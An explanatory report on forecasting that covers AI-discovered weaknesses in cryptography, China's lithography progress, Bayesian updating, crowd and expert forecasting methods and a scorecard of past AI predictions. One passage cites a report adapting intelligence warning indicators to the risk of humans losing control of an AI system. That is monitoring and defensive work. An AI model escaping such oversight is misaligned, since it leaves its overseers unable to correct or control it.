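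Breaking an easier form of encryption first could give some warning. The cat-qubit study proposes breaking a 512-bit version of a related, older kind, which would take about 6,700 cat qubits and 21 minutes, compared with at most 30,000 cat qubits and an hour for a 256-bit elliptic curve. Such demonstrations will matter more if researchers keep withholding their best attack methods, as Google now does, because outsiders will know less about how large a machine an attacker needs.

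## How do forecasts change when AI finds weaknesses in cryptography?

Forecasts of when today's encryption will fail have mostly been based on progress in quantum hardware, but someone could also find a mathematical shortcut that breaks it on ordinary computers. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, but kept the details secret. Forecasters should therefore raise the probability that encryption will be broken early, especially in the next few years. However, no public evidence shows that anyone can break the internet's main encryption methods today.

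### The events of November and December 2026

- Early November: Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1,024-bit keys, an obsolete length. One concerns an older protection for digital signatures, and the other makes it cheaper to break many keys together. Neither threatens keys of 2,048 bits or more, according to *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), a Russian news report.
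- 30 November: Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards. Rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, but they did not prove true, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*.
- 2 December: The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, and called this "a significant threat". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies backed the government's call for faster migration, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.
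- The same week: The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Axios reported that Google had received the same request, according to *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, a Turkish news report.
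- 5 December: OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They said the findings did not affect the US post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public.

### Inferring a secret from behaviour

Outsiders don't know which systems the weaknesses affect, how much they speed up an attack, or how much computing power an attack would need. They have to infer this from how informed people behave. They can also infer less than they used to from the lack of a published attack, because the companies have said they will not publish their methods.

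On 2 December the investor Nic Carter suggested two explanations for the NSA's warning, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). Either an AI company had found a faster way to attack RSA or elliptic curves with ordinary computers, or the NSA was worried about Anthropic's lattice result. On 5 December the companies ruled out the second explanation by saying that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers. Their statement didn't prove the first, but the NSA's wording supports it. The agency listed the new threat "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", which would be an odd way to describe another quantum attack.

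The two government statements differ in tone but don't contradict each other, because a threat can be significant without being both immediate and widespread. In *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*, Mozilla's cryptographers assume an "immediate but narrow threat", in which a well-funded government could attack a few valuable targets. The companies' phrase "to the public" also fits this. But the difference in tone may only reflect the audiences, since the NSA wrote its warning for operators of military and intelligence systems and the joint statement was for everyone. As The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* points out, new national security systems must resist quantum attack from 1 January 2027. That procurement deadline explains some of the urgency, but not why the agency mentioned new discoveries.

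OpenAI and Anthropic's own migration is better evidence than anyone's choice of words. They know what they found, and they have moved the completion date for their own systems from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, though this is still only a plan. Rushing such a change is expensive and can cause outages. Still, they may be preparing for what their next models, or a competitor's, will find. They are also unusually attractive targets for spies, and they would look careless if they urged others to hurry but took years themselves.

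By 4 December Google and Mozilla had also announced moves away from P-256, a common 256-bit elliptic curve. Google's Chrome will show a full-page warning from 15 March on sites whose certificates depend on it, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*. The three-month delay is only weak evidence that Google thinks criminals cannot yet forge such certificates, because more than half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key and an immediate ban would have cut people off from much of the web. Mozilla, which has no inside information, plans to favour a larger elliptic curve in the interim where post-quantum encryption is unavailable. That would help against a modest speed-up in attacks, but not against a method that defeats elliptic curves of any practical size.

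People with inside information are more alarmed. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said the company had been briefed and called the finding "a big deal". He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be broken, according to Denar.mk's *Маск го загрижи светот*, a Macedonian news report. That is sensible advice for defenders, who must prepare for the worst case, but a forecaster shouldn't treat it as an estimate of probability. Cloudflare also sells internet security services.

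The NSA's advice to adopt post-quantum standards is little evidence of how serious the weaknesses are, because the agency had given the same advice for years. The advice helps more to show where the weaknesses are, because the agency still recommends lattice-based standards and so presumably thinks the new findings leave those standards intact.

The reported request to pause research suggests that the NSA took the findings seriously before the public heard of them. But an agency that both protects and breaks codes would want control over even a fairly weak new method of attack. The request may also have been narrower than a halt. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* says the agency asked the companies to confine the work to small teams that coordinate with it. The most specific claim about the findings is in the Axios report, which says the companies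 told the government that they hadn't broken existing systems but might be close to doing so, given enough computing power.

#### What does the fall in Bitcoin's price add?

Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve signatures, so a thief who could break them could spend other people's coins. Bitcoin's price fell from above $59,000 on the afternoon of 2 December to $48,260 two days later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why a cybersecurity scare sent bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies down sharply* (2026). That is a drop of at least 18%. If investors had previously ignored the risk, and expected a coin to be worth nothing after a break and its old price otherwise, the drop would mean they now saw an 18% chance of a break.

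That figure is probably too high. Trading platforms automatically closed more than $2 billion of cryptocurrency bets in 24 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Bitcoin Price Crashes 12% To Two-Year Low as NSA and Tech Giants*, and forced selling pushes prices down further. Bitcoin had already lost about 39% of its value earlier in the year, before the warning. Most traders had only the public statements to go on, so a forecaster who has already taken those into account should barely change the forecast because of the price drop.

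### Why the lattice result is a separate question

The withheld weaknesses affect cryptography that people are trying to replace, while Anthropic's lattice result affects some of the replacements. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and finding certain points becomes extremely hard when the grid has hundreds of dimensions. Two of the main US post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on this difficulty for their security. They use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns keep the keys short but might also help an attacker.

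Anthropic's unreleased Claude model found a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. At real key sizes, it is far slower than existing attacks, which are also impractical. Vadim Lyubashevsky, an IBM cryptographer quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, says even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be enough (the observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms).

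The result still matters for long-range forecasts. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's blog post *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Anthropic said it had less long-term confidence in structured lattices but more in unstructured ones. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers that examined the work, advised organisations to keep migrating from older systems, because a quantum computer could break those with far fewer resources.

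The panel also encouraged hybrids, which combine two kinds of encryption so that an attacker has to break both. Suppose a company thinks there is a 40% chance that elliptic curves will fail within ten years and a 5% chance that ML-KEM will. If the two risks are independent, a hybrid has a 2% chance of failing (0.40 × 0.05). The risks may not be independent now that people are using the same AI models to search for weaknesses in both, but the hybrid's chance of failing can't exceed 5%. If the company waited for a perfect replacement instead, it would still face the 40% risk.

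### Does the old base rate still hold?

Until 2026, forecasters had good reason to consider a mathematical shortcut unlikely. The best published method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers, the number field sieve, dates from the early 1990s, and researchers have only refined it since. If nobody replaced it in the 32 years from 1994 to 2025, adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to that record gives about a 3% chance (1 ÷ 34) of a replacement in any given year.

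That rate reflects how often human mathematicians succeeded. Business Standard's *AI's mathematical advances challenge assumptions behind digital security* argues that assumptions about where weaknesses might lie also rest on human intuition, and that AI does mathematics differently. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. HAWK's developers withdrew it from the US standards competition the next day, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. Counting the November results and the withheld findings, AI has contributed to more notable advances in five months than we would expect from the old rate.

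But most of these advances differ in kind from the one forecasters fear. The HAWK attack cut the estimated effort for the smallest version by a factor of about 67 million (2²⁶). The same speed-up would reduce an attack of 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, which an ordinary computer could finish within hours. An attack of 2¹²⁸ steps, roughly what the best published method needs for a 256-bit elliptic curve, would still take 2¹⁰² steps and remain infeasible.

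AI's successes in pure mathematics are even less direct evidence. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, wouldn't by itself provide a fast way to find the prime factors of an RSA key. More generally, Knodel (2026) writes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that weakening a mathematical assumption doesn't necessarily break a system built on it.

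Some reported breakthroughs are also wrong. In April 2024 Yilei Chen announced a quantum attack on lattices, and experts took eight days to find the error, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography*. Anyone can check a complete attack by running it. A claimed speed-up is harder to check, because even a computer-checked proof may prove a slightly different statement from the one that matters, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). Outsiders cannot run an attack or check a proof that is kept secret. A British official has called the discovery valid, which makes a mistake unlikely but does not show how strong the discovery is in practice.

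#### Widening the forecast

A constant annual rate is a poor model here, because a practical shortcut either exists or it doesn't. The chance that someone finds one is

P(found) = P(exists) × P(found, given that it exists)

AI mainly raises the second factor, the chance that someone finds a shortcut if one exists. Denar.mk reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told The Guardian that AI would almost certainly find a way to break RSA with ordinary computers if there is one. If a forecaster sees a 25% chance that a practical shortcut exists, and human mathematicians would have a 20% chance of finding it within ten years, the probability of a break in that period is 5%. If AI raises the chance of finding it to 80%, the probability of a break rises to 20%.

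Quantum computers remain a separate route to the same result. The table uses 38% for a quantum break within ten years, about the middle of the range in the Global Risk Institute's survey. The other inputs are invented to show how the calculation works, and it treats the two routes as independent:

| Chance of a break | Within two years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computer | 2% | 38% |
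| Ordinary computers, without AI | 1% | 5% |
| Ordinary computers, with AI | 5% | 20% |
| Either route, without AI | 3% | 41% |
| Either route, with AI | 7% | 50% |

The two-year chance more than doubles, while the ten-year chance rises by less than a quarter. A forecaster who moved the whole quantum forecast a few years earlier would miss this, because a shortcut needs no new hardware and could arrive at any time. The result also depends heavily on the chance that a practical shortcut exists. If that chance is 10%, the ten-year total is 43%, and if it is 50%, the total is 63%.

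Failed searches should eventually lower these numbers. If AI had an 80% chance of finding an existing shortcut within ten years and found none, the chance that one exists would fall from 25% to about 6%. Outsiders can update their forecasts this way only if AI companies report their failures. This is one reason the review group asked the companies to publish what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had spent.

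Forecasters could better estimate how many weaknesses remain if they also knew whether OpenAI and Anthropic found the same ones. If both had found the same three, similar models would probably find few more. If each had found three but only one matched, a standard method for estimating wildlife populations would put the total at about nine (3 × 3 ÷ 1), of which the companies would have found five.

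### Should the companies keep looking?

The case for restricting the research is that a finding can leak long before everyone has replaced the affected systems. OpenAI's and Anthropic's security can withstand ordinary attacks but not espionage by foreign states, according to a Financial Times report described in Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026). Post-quantum encryption protects only 52% of the connections that Firefox starts, and some devices can't be updated at all. Switching to new encryption also can't protect encrypted data that an adversary has already copied.

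OpenAI and Anthropic reply, following the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Their own experience supports this, since the two competitors found weaknesses separately within a few months and a third could probably do so too. Cryptographers also trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at finding weaknesses, because the world is choosing new algorithms anyway. HAWK's developers, for example, could withdraw it before it had become a standard.

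These arguments apply to different targets. Testing proposed standards in public has large benefits and puts few people at risk, while publishing an attack on a system that billions of people use could do serious harm. For systems already in use, the companies have continued the research but restricted who can see the results. That is reasonable if they can keep the findings from being stolen, but outsiders have more reason to doubt this than any other part of the companies' case.

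Secrecy also creates uncertainty. During the weeks when Anthropic was sharing its lattice papers privately, rumours about RSA spread far enough that Germany's cybersecurity agency looked into them. The companies could reduce this uncertainty without revealing a method. If an attack is practical, they could use it to solve a public code-breaking challenge. If it is only a partial speed-up, they might be able to publish a cryptographic proof of the computing resources it needs, as Google's researchers did for their quantum circuits.

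## How are observations turned into probabilities?

Forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it as evidence arrives. China's effort to build its own lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, shows how this works when there is only one precedent. No customer in China has been able to buy an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine from ASML, the only company that sells them. Chinese chipmakers rely on older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, in which a layer of water helps to focus the light. They can make 7 nm chips with these machines by exposing the same layer of a chip several times.

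### A base rate from one company's history

AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026, estimates when China will use its own EUV machines for large-scale production of 5 nm chips. It uses ASML's history in two ways:

- Time since the work began: 23 years passed between the founding of an industry research consortium in 1997 and TSMC's first 5 nm production with EUV in 2020. If China's effort began with the Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, the same interval gives 2038. If it began in earnest in 2021, when Huawei took on a central role, the answer is 2044.
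- Time since a comparable machine: China had a prototype in 2025 that resembles the demonstration machines ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008. TSMC's 5 nm production followed 12 to 14 years later, which gives 2037 to 2039.

The same two methods give 2032 to 2038 for large-scale 7 nm production with Chinese immersion DUV machines.

The bank UBS reached a similar view in September 2026. According to TrendForce, UBS analysts put China about where ASML stood in 2004, roughly 15 years before ASML began mass-producing EUV systems. Counting 15 years from 2026 gives 2041. UBS's view adds little confidence, because UBS also compared China with ASML.

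A forecaster then has to decide how China's path will differ from ASML's. China can skip some dead ends, such as the xenon that ASML tried in its light source before switching to tin droplets. It can also hire ASML's former engineers and buy second-hand parts, and its government will pay for work that has no commercial case yet. But ASML could rely on world-leading suppliers, such as Zeiss in optics, while Chinese companies have less than 1% of the market for the light-sensitive chemicals used even in older DUV machines. Chinese chipmakers have also been reluctant to test domestic machines when they could get better ones from ASML. AI Futures Project doesn't quantify these adjustments, but argues that anyone who forecasts either milestone for the 2020s needs strong evidence.

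### Updating by Bayes' rule

Apparently strong evidence came in December 2025, when Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

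Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that such a report should cause:

P(event | report) = P(event) × P(report | event) ÷ P(report)

P(report | event) is the chance that the report would have appeared if the event is going to happen. P(report) is its overall chance of appearing, whether or not the event is going to happen.

Take the event to be that China mass-produces chips with its own EUV machines by the end of 2032. All the numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose a forecaster gave this a 10% chance before the report, and thinks there was a 60% chance of such a report if mass production really is coming by then. If there was a 30% chance of the same report with mass production still further off, the calculation is:

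0.10 × 0.60 ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.06 ÷ 0.33 = 18%

The result depends heavily on that 30%:

| Chance of the report if mass production is further off | Chance of mass production by 2032, after the report |
|---|---|
| 10% | 40% |
| 30% | 18% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 60% | 10% (no change) |

ASML's history suggests that the lower rows are closer to the truth. ASML told Reuters that it built its first working prototype in 2001, and chips made with its machines went on sale only in 2019. So a country could easily have a prototype while still a decade or more from mass production, especially if it can salvage parts from old ASML machines, as the Shenzhen team did.

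The report could appear only if the prototype existed and reporters found out about it. If reporters were equally likely to find out whether or not mass production is coming by 2032, the project's secrecy doesn't affect the update, and the forecaster only has to compare how likely the prototype was to exist in each case. For the forecast to rise from 10% to 40%, the prototype would have to be six times as likely if mass production is coming by 2032 as if it is further off. Even if the prototype were certain to exist when mass production is coming by 2032, its probability of existing otherwise could be no more than one in six.

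The result also depends on the starting probability. A forecaster who relies on the base rate might begin at 2%, and the same report, with the 60% and 30% used above, would raise that only to 4%. The starting estimate should not already include the evidence used to update it. AI Futures Project's range of 2037 to 2039 is calculated from the Shenzhen prototype, so anyone who started there and then updated on the Reuters report would count the prototype twice. The range of 2038 to 2044 doesn't use the prototype, so it is a safer starting point.

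The forecaster can add later evidence in the same way. This is easier with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The forecaster multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the evidence is if the event is coming as it is if the event isn't. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The report in the 30% case has a likelihood ratio of 2, so the odds become 2 to 9.

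In March 2026 leading Chinese chip executives wrote that different institutions had made breakthroughs in EUV components but that combining these into a complete system was still a challenge, according to The Business Times' *China’s top chip bosses urge supportive policies to create ‘China’s ASML’*. That is slightly discouraging, so the forecaster might use a ratio of 0.8, which lowers the chance from 18% to 15%. In October a Chinese startup showed a 15-watt EUV light source with 90% domestic components, though Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* described it as years away from being viable. A ratio of 1.2 would bring the chance back to about 18%. Multiplying ratios like this is valid only if each piece of evidence is new, so ten articles that repeat the Reuters report should count once.

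### Breaking a large question into measurable ones

Many questions that interest governments are too vague to be given a probability. For example, nobody can say exactly when "US–China tensions" have risen. Foretell, a project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tried to solve this by forecasting measurable quantities that bear on the larger question. It adapted a proposal by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had co-founded the team that won a US intelligence forecasting tournament.

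Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, describe the method with three scenarios for 2025. In one, tensions rise while the AI industry booms. In another, tensions rise while the industry declines and comes to depend on defence money. In the last, tensions ease and the industry booms with a global, remote workforce. They left out the fourth combination, falling tensions and a declining industry, because the experts they consulted thought it unlikely. They then proceeded as follows:

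1. List the trends that would lead to each scenario, such as rising tensions or more military spending on AI research.
2. Choose quantities that measure each trend. For tensions they used US–China trade, visas for highly skilled Chinese workers, American opinion of China, and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace.
3. Project each quantity forward from its past values, and separately ask a crowd to forecast it. Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students.
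4. Divide the gap between the crowd's forecast and the projection by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval. The result, called the trend departure, is large when the crowd expects something that the past would not lead one to expect.
5. Average the departures for each trend.

For example, the crowd expected US–China trade of $505 billion in 2021, which was $142 billion below the projection. The confidence interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure was 0.9. The other three measures of tension had departures of 1.1, 0.5 and 0, for an average of 0.6 across all four. If an analyst gave trade half the weight and the airspace flights a tenth, the average would be 0.8.

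Dividing by the interval gives a second shock a lower score than a first one of the same size, even though two in a row might be more worrying. In 2019, trade was $109 billion below its projection, a smaller gap than the one forecast for 2021. But the interval for 2019 was only $71 billion wide, so the departure was larger, at 1.5. The 2019 shock then made the past data more variable, which widened the later interval.

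The crowd's forecasts favoured the two scenarios with rising tensions. To turn these departures from trend into probabilities, an analyst would need to estimate how likely they would be under each scenario and then apply Bayes' rule. Page and colleagues did not even combine the trends into one score per scenario, because with so few measures, doing so would have magnified their errors.

#### What a resolvable question needs

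Foretell later became INFER, at the University of Maryland, and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative, whose archive is still online although the programme has ended. One of Foretell's own questions there, *What will be the value, in dollars, of U.S. exports* (2020), asked about American chip exports to China in the first half of 2021. It had most of what a question needs if people are to agree on the answer later:

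- A quantity and a period: the dollar value of exports from January to June 2021.
- A source: the United Nations' Comtrade database.
- A definition: everything under tariff code 8542, which covers integrated circuits.
- A closing date: 1 March 2021. Forecasters could by then have known something about January and February, but not the total.
- A set of possible answers: five bands, from less than $3.9 billion to more than $5.7 billion.

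The 62 forecasters gave the highest probability, 34%, to a figure between $4.5 billion and $5.1 billion. The true figure was above $5.7 billion, an outcome they had given a probability of 11%.

Even this question had flaws. A total of exactly $4.5 billion would have fallen into two bands, and one of exactly $3.9 billion into none, though neither was likely to matter. More seriously, the question didn't mention Hong Kong, which trade statistics list separately and through which many chips reach mainland China.

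A question can also resolve clearly and still be hard to interpret. This one was meant to inform a set of scenarios for the semiconductor industry. In one, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, the United States and its allies expand their controls on chip exports and China responds with larger subsidies. Falling exports would seem to point towards that scenario. Rising exports could mean either that trade policy has relaxed or that Chinese companies expect new controls and are stocking up, as they did with high-bandwidth memory in 2024. An analyst couldn't tell which from the export figure alone.

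#### Using a crowd to settle disagreements

In a follow-up study, CSET asked how the relationship between the US Defense Department and Silicon Valley would change. It divided 17 experts and policymakers into those who expected the relationship to improve over five years and those who did not. Both groups and a crowd of nearly 400 people forecast the same measurable quantities.

The two groups differed clearly on three of these quantities: big technology companies' revenue, the value of their defence contracts, and the share of Americans with little confidence in the military. The crowd agreed with the pessimists on all three. The groups also disagreed about the effect of a stronger American technology sector. Nearly half of the optimists thought it would improve the relationship, and none of the pessimists did. A crowd can help with disagreements about future revenue, but not with this one.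 In terms of Bayes' rule, the two groups had different likelihood ratios for the same evidence.

### Crowds and expert panels

An organisation can also ask a few specialists for a forecast. The Delphi method, which RAND developed, surveys selected experts in several rounds and asks for their reasons as well as their estimates. *The Delphi method*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook from OTexts, explains that the experts don't meet, so a facilitator passes the important information between them. Each expert can then revise their estimate without defending it in front of colleagues. According to *Modernizing defense through crowdsourcing*, crowd forecasting usually involves more people than Delphi and puts more emphasis on scoring and rewarding accuracy.

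RAND invented the Delphi method, but a later RAND report, *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), advised against using it until experiments had given it a sound scientific basis.

Half a century later RAND tested both methods on Chinese lithography. Its forecasting platform ran two questions from October 2024 to the end of November. *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) asked whether, before 2026, a Chinese organisation would make immersion DUV machines able to process at least 140 wafers an hour. The crowd put the chance at 37%. *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) asked the same about EUV machines, with a threshold of 90 wafers an hour and a deadline of 2030, and the crowd put the chance at 45%. Both thresholds were about half the speed of ASML's latest models, and machines used only for research or demonstration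 did not count.

RAND planned from the start to compare these answers with those of its own analysts, and published the comparison in May 2026 as *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap*. According to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly, the expert group, which used the Delphi method in a workshop, was slightly more accurate than the crowd, and both named similar factors as important.

This is very weak evidence that experts forecast better. By May 2026 only the DUV question had passed its deadline, so at most one outcome was available to measure accuracy. The answer was almost certainly no. China began series production of immersion DUV machines only in 2026, with about five planned for that year and 20 for 2027, according to Potkin, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*. The crowd's 37% therefore has a Brier score of 0.14, and any panel that gave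 a lower probability would have done better. But even if the true chance had been exactly 37%, the answer would have been no 63% of the time, and the more sceptical group would then have scored better with a less accurate probability.

RAND also didn't score the two questions, so participants had less reason to be careful. Scoring is one of the main advantages of crowd forecasting.

#### How wording changes the number

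The 45% probability for EUV looks very high compared with a base rate that starts in 2037, but other published forecasts are even higher. On Metaculus' *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (2023), 37 forecasters put the chance at 85% in September 2025.

These numbers are for different events. A company can market a machine as soon as it has one to offer, whereas RAND's question required a machine fast enough for a factory, and AI Futures Project requires large-scale production of chips. ASML shipped its first demonstration EUV machines in 2006, but its customers began commercial production with EUV only in 2019. The choice of milestone could therefore move the forecast date by more than a decade.

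The wording explains only part of the difference between the forecasts. ASML shipped its first high-volume EUV machine in 2017, and customers were using it commercially two years later. If the crowd had expected a similar delay in China, its 45% forecast would imply a good chance of large-scale production soon after 2030. The crowd and AI Futures Project therefore also disagreed about how fast China can move.

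### Indicators, indications and false alarms

Intelligence services often can't wait for enough cases to calculate a base rate, so they list the signs they would expect to see before an event and then watch for them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, adapts this method, called indications and warning, to the risk that people lose control of an AI system. It distinguishes an indicator, a sign one would expect, from an indication, documented evidence that the sign has appeared. Its warning levels depend partly on where the signs appear. Signs seen only in research settings justify the lowest alert, and repeated incidents in real use justify a higher one.

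The same distinction helps with Chinese EUV machines:

| Indicator | Indication by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A prototype produces EUV light | Yes, since early 2025 |
| The prototype makes working chips | None reported |
| Chinese chipmakers use domestic machines in production | None for EUV; SMIC tested an immersion DUV machine in 2025 |
| Domestic suppliers can replace foreign parts and chemicals | Partly for the light source, hardly at all for the light-sensitive chemicals |

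The AI Futures Project considers factory use the most valuable of these signs and advises against giving single announcements much weight. This follows from Bayes' rule, because a laboratory may announce a breakthrough whether mass production is five years away or twenty, but a chipmaker is unlikely to risk expensive wafers on a machine that barely works.

Announcements can still cause false alarms. In March 2025, *China Develops Domestic EUV Tool, ASML Monopoly in Trouble* reported that a machine at a Huawei site would enter trial production in the third quarter and mass production in 2026. That December, Reuters' sources described a prototype that had not made a working chip.

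An analyst who reacted by ignoring every rumour would have made the opposite mistake and missed a warning. The Shenzhen prototype already existed in April 2025, when ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. The public learned of the prototype only in December. The chief executive may still be right about how long mass production will take, but outsiders had missed the first sign on the list for most of a year.

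*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (Qian, December 2026), an essay on American views of China's AI industry, describes three habits that lead to false alarms. Observers mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture. The July 2026 news of "mass production" of DUV machines was easy to misread in the third way. ASML's shares fell 8%, although *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) put China's planned output at five machines a year and ASML's at 130.

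#### Choosing when to warn

Analysts can reduce false alarms by demanding more signs before they warn, but they will then miss more events. Suppose an analyst watches three independent indicators. Each has an 80% chance of appearing if an event is coming within two years and a 20% chance if it is not. The event has a 5% chance to begin with. These numbers are also invented:

| Signs seen | Chance of this if the event is coming | Chance of this if it is not | Chance of the event afterwards |
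|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 51% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 38% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 38% | 10% | 17% |
| 3 | 51% | 1% | 77% |

If the analyst warns whenever at least one sign appears, they will catch about 99% of events but also raise false alarms in nearly half of the periods in which nothing happens. Waiting for two signs catches 90% of events and reduces false alarms to 10% of those periods. Waiting for all three nearly eliminates false alarms but misses almost half of the events.

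Finding only one of three expected signs makes the event less likely, because the two missing signs are evidence against it. People who record only the signs they find will overlook this. However, missing signs count for less when a government is hiding them, and three signs from the same leak should count as one.

### How likely, and how much it would matter

When to warn also depends on how much harm the event would do. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. This figure describes the consequences of a shock and doesn't imply that one is likely.

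Epoch AI traced chips through input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. It used the tables to model a disruption in Taiwan and a separation of the American and Chinese economies. The tables matter because most companies buy chips inside other products. Suppose a carmaker spends 2% of its budget directly on chips and 10% on electronics, and chips make up a fifth of the cost of those electronics. Chips then account for 4% of its spending, twice the share it buys directly.

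A forecaster can calculate the expected loss from an event by multiplying its probability by its cost. If a shock had a 3% chance of occurring in a given year and would cost the United States $100 billion, the expected loss would be $3 billion. If the shock would cost China 2.7 times as much, China's expected loss would be $8.1 billion. If new evidence raised the probability to 6%, both expected losses would double.

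Exposure can also affect likelihood, because a government that would lose a lot from a shock has more reason to avoid causing one. But the United States might be more willing to restrict the chip trade if it knew that China would suffer more. The same figure of 2.7 could therefore mean that one kind of shock is less likely and another more likely.

The figure also applies only to chips. The University of Virginia's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* examined the materials used in microelectronics and found that the United States is disproportionately exposed to disruption by exporters of processed inputs, especially China, while China generally depends less on its suppliers. An analyst considering a Chinese ban on exports of such materials would get the wrong answer from Epoch AI's ratio.

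National averages also don't show which companies would be hurt. In late 2026 the US government made it much harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced Nvidia chips abroad. Rented chips provide nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth, according to IFP figures in Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. If the new measures stopped half of each, China would lose a little over a fifth of its supply. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles that would reduce the effect on them. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have no other business to support them and must keep releasing new models to raise money.

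Differences like these determine how much evidence each company should wait for. Protection is worth buying when the chance of the event exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. A company that can spend $4 million on spare chips to avoid a $20 million loss should act once the chance of a shock exceeds 20%. In the example with three indicators, that means waiting for all three signs. A company that would lose 2.7 times as much, or $54 million, should act above about 7%, so two signs would be enough.

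## How accurate have these forecasts been?

Forecasters have done fairly well on broad quantities that grow steadily, such as the world's computing power, but badly on particular government decisions and the timing of business deals. The evidence for both is thin because published scorecards are small, forecasters usually grade themselves, and few attached probabilities to their predictions.

### Sixty-nine predictions, sorted by subject

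The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, has the longest of these records. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the following edition grades. The 69 graded predictions made between 2018 and 2025 comprise 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The score is 48% counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for partials.

Their own breakdown by subject leaves out the 2025 predictions, but State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists all 69 with a subject label and a reason for each grade. Sorting the full list gives:

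| Subject | Hits | Partials | Misses | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 7 | 1 | 3 | 68% |
| Research | 10 | 3 | 5 | 64% |
| Policy | 3 | 3 | 1 | 64% |
| Safety, biology, talent and tools | 5 | 1 | 3 | 61% |
| Media | 2 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Hardware | 3 | 1 | 4 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 2 | 2 | 3 | 43% |
| Investment | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% |

The three worst subjects together scored 42% on 19 predictions, compared with 63% on the other 50. With so few predictions, chance could explain the gap.

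The "hardware" label can also be misleading, because none of the eight predictions under it was about how many chips anyone would make. Three of the four misses were about company values and takeovers. For example, the 2021 edition predicted that ASML's market value would reach $500 billion within a year, but it was about $165 billion. The fourth was a 2018 prediction that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war.

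The policy results overstate how well the forecasts predicted government action, because two of the three hits didn't require a government to do anything new. One was that global AI governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments, and the other was about how AI companies collect data. Across all subjects, ten predictions required a government, a politician or an international body to take a new step. The only hit among them was that competition authorities would investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Five others were partials and four were misses.

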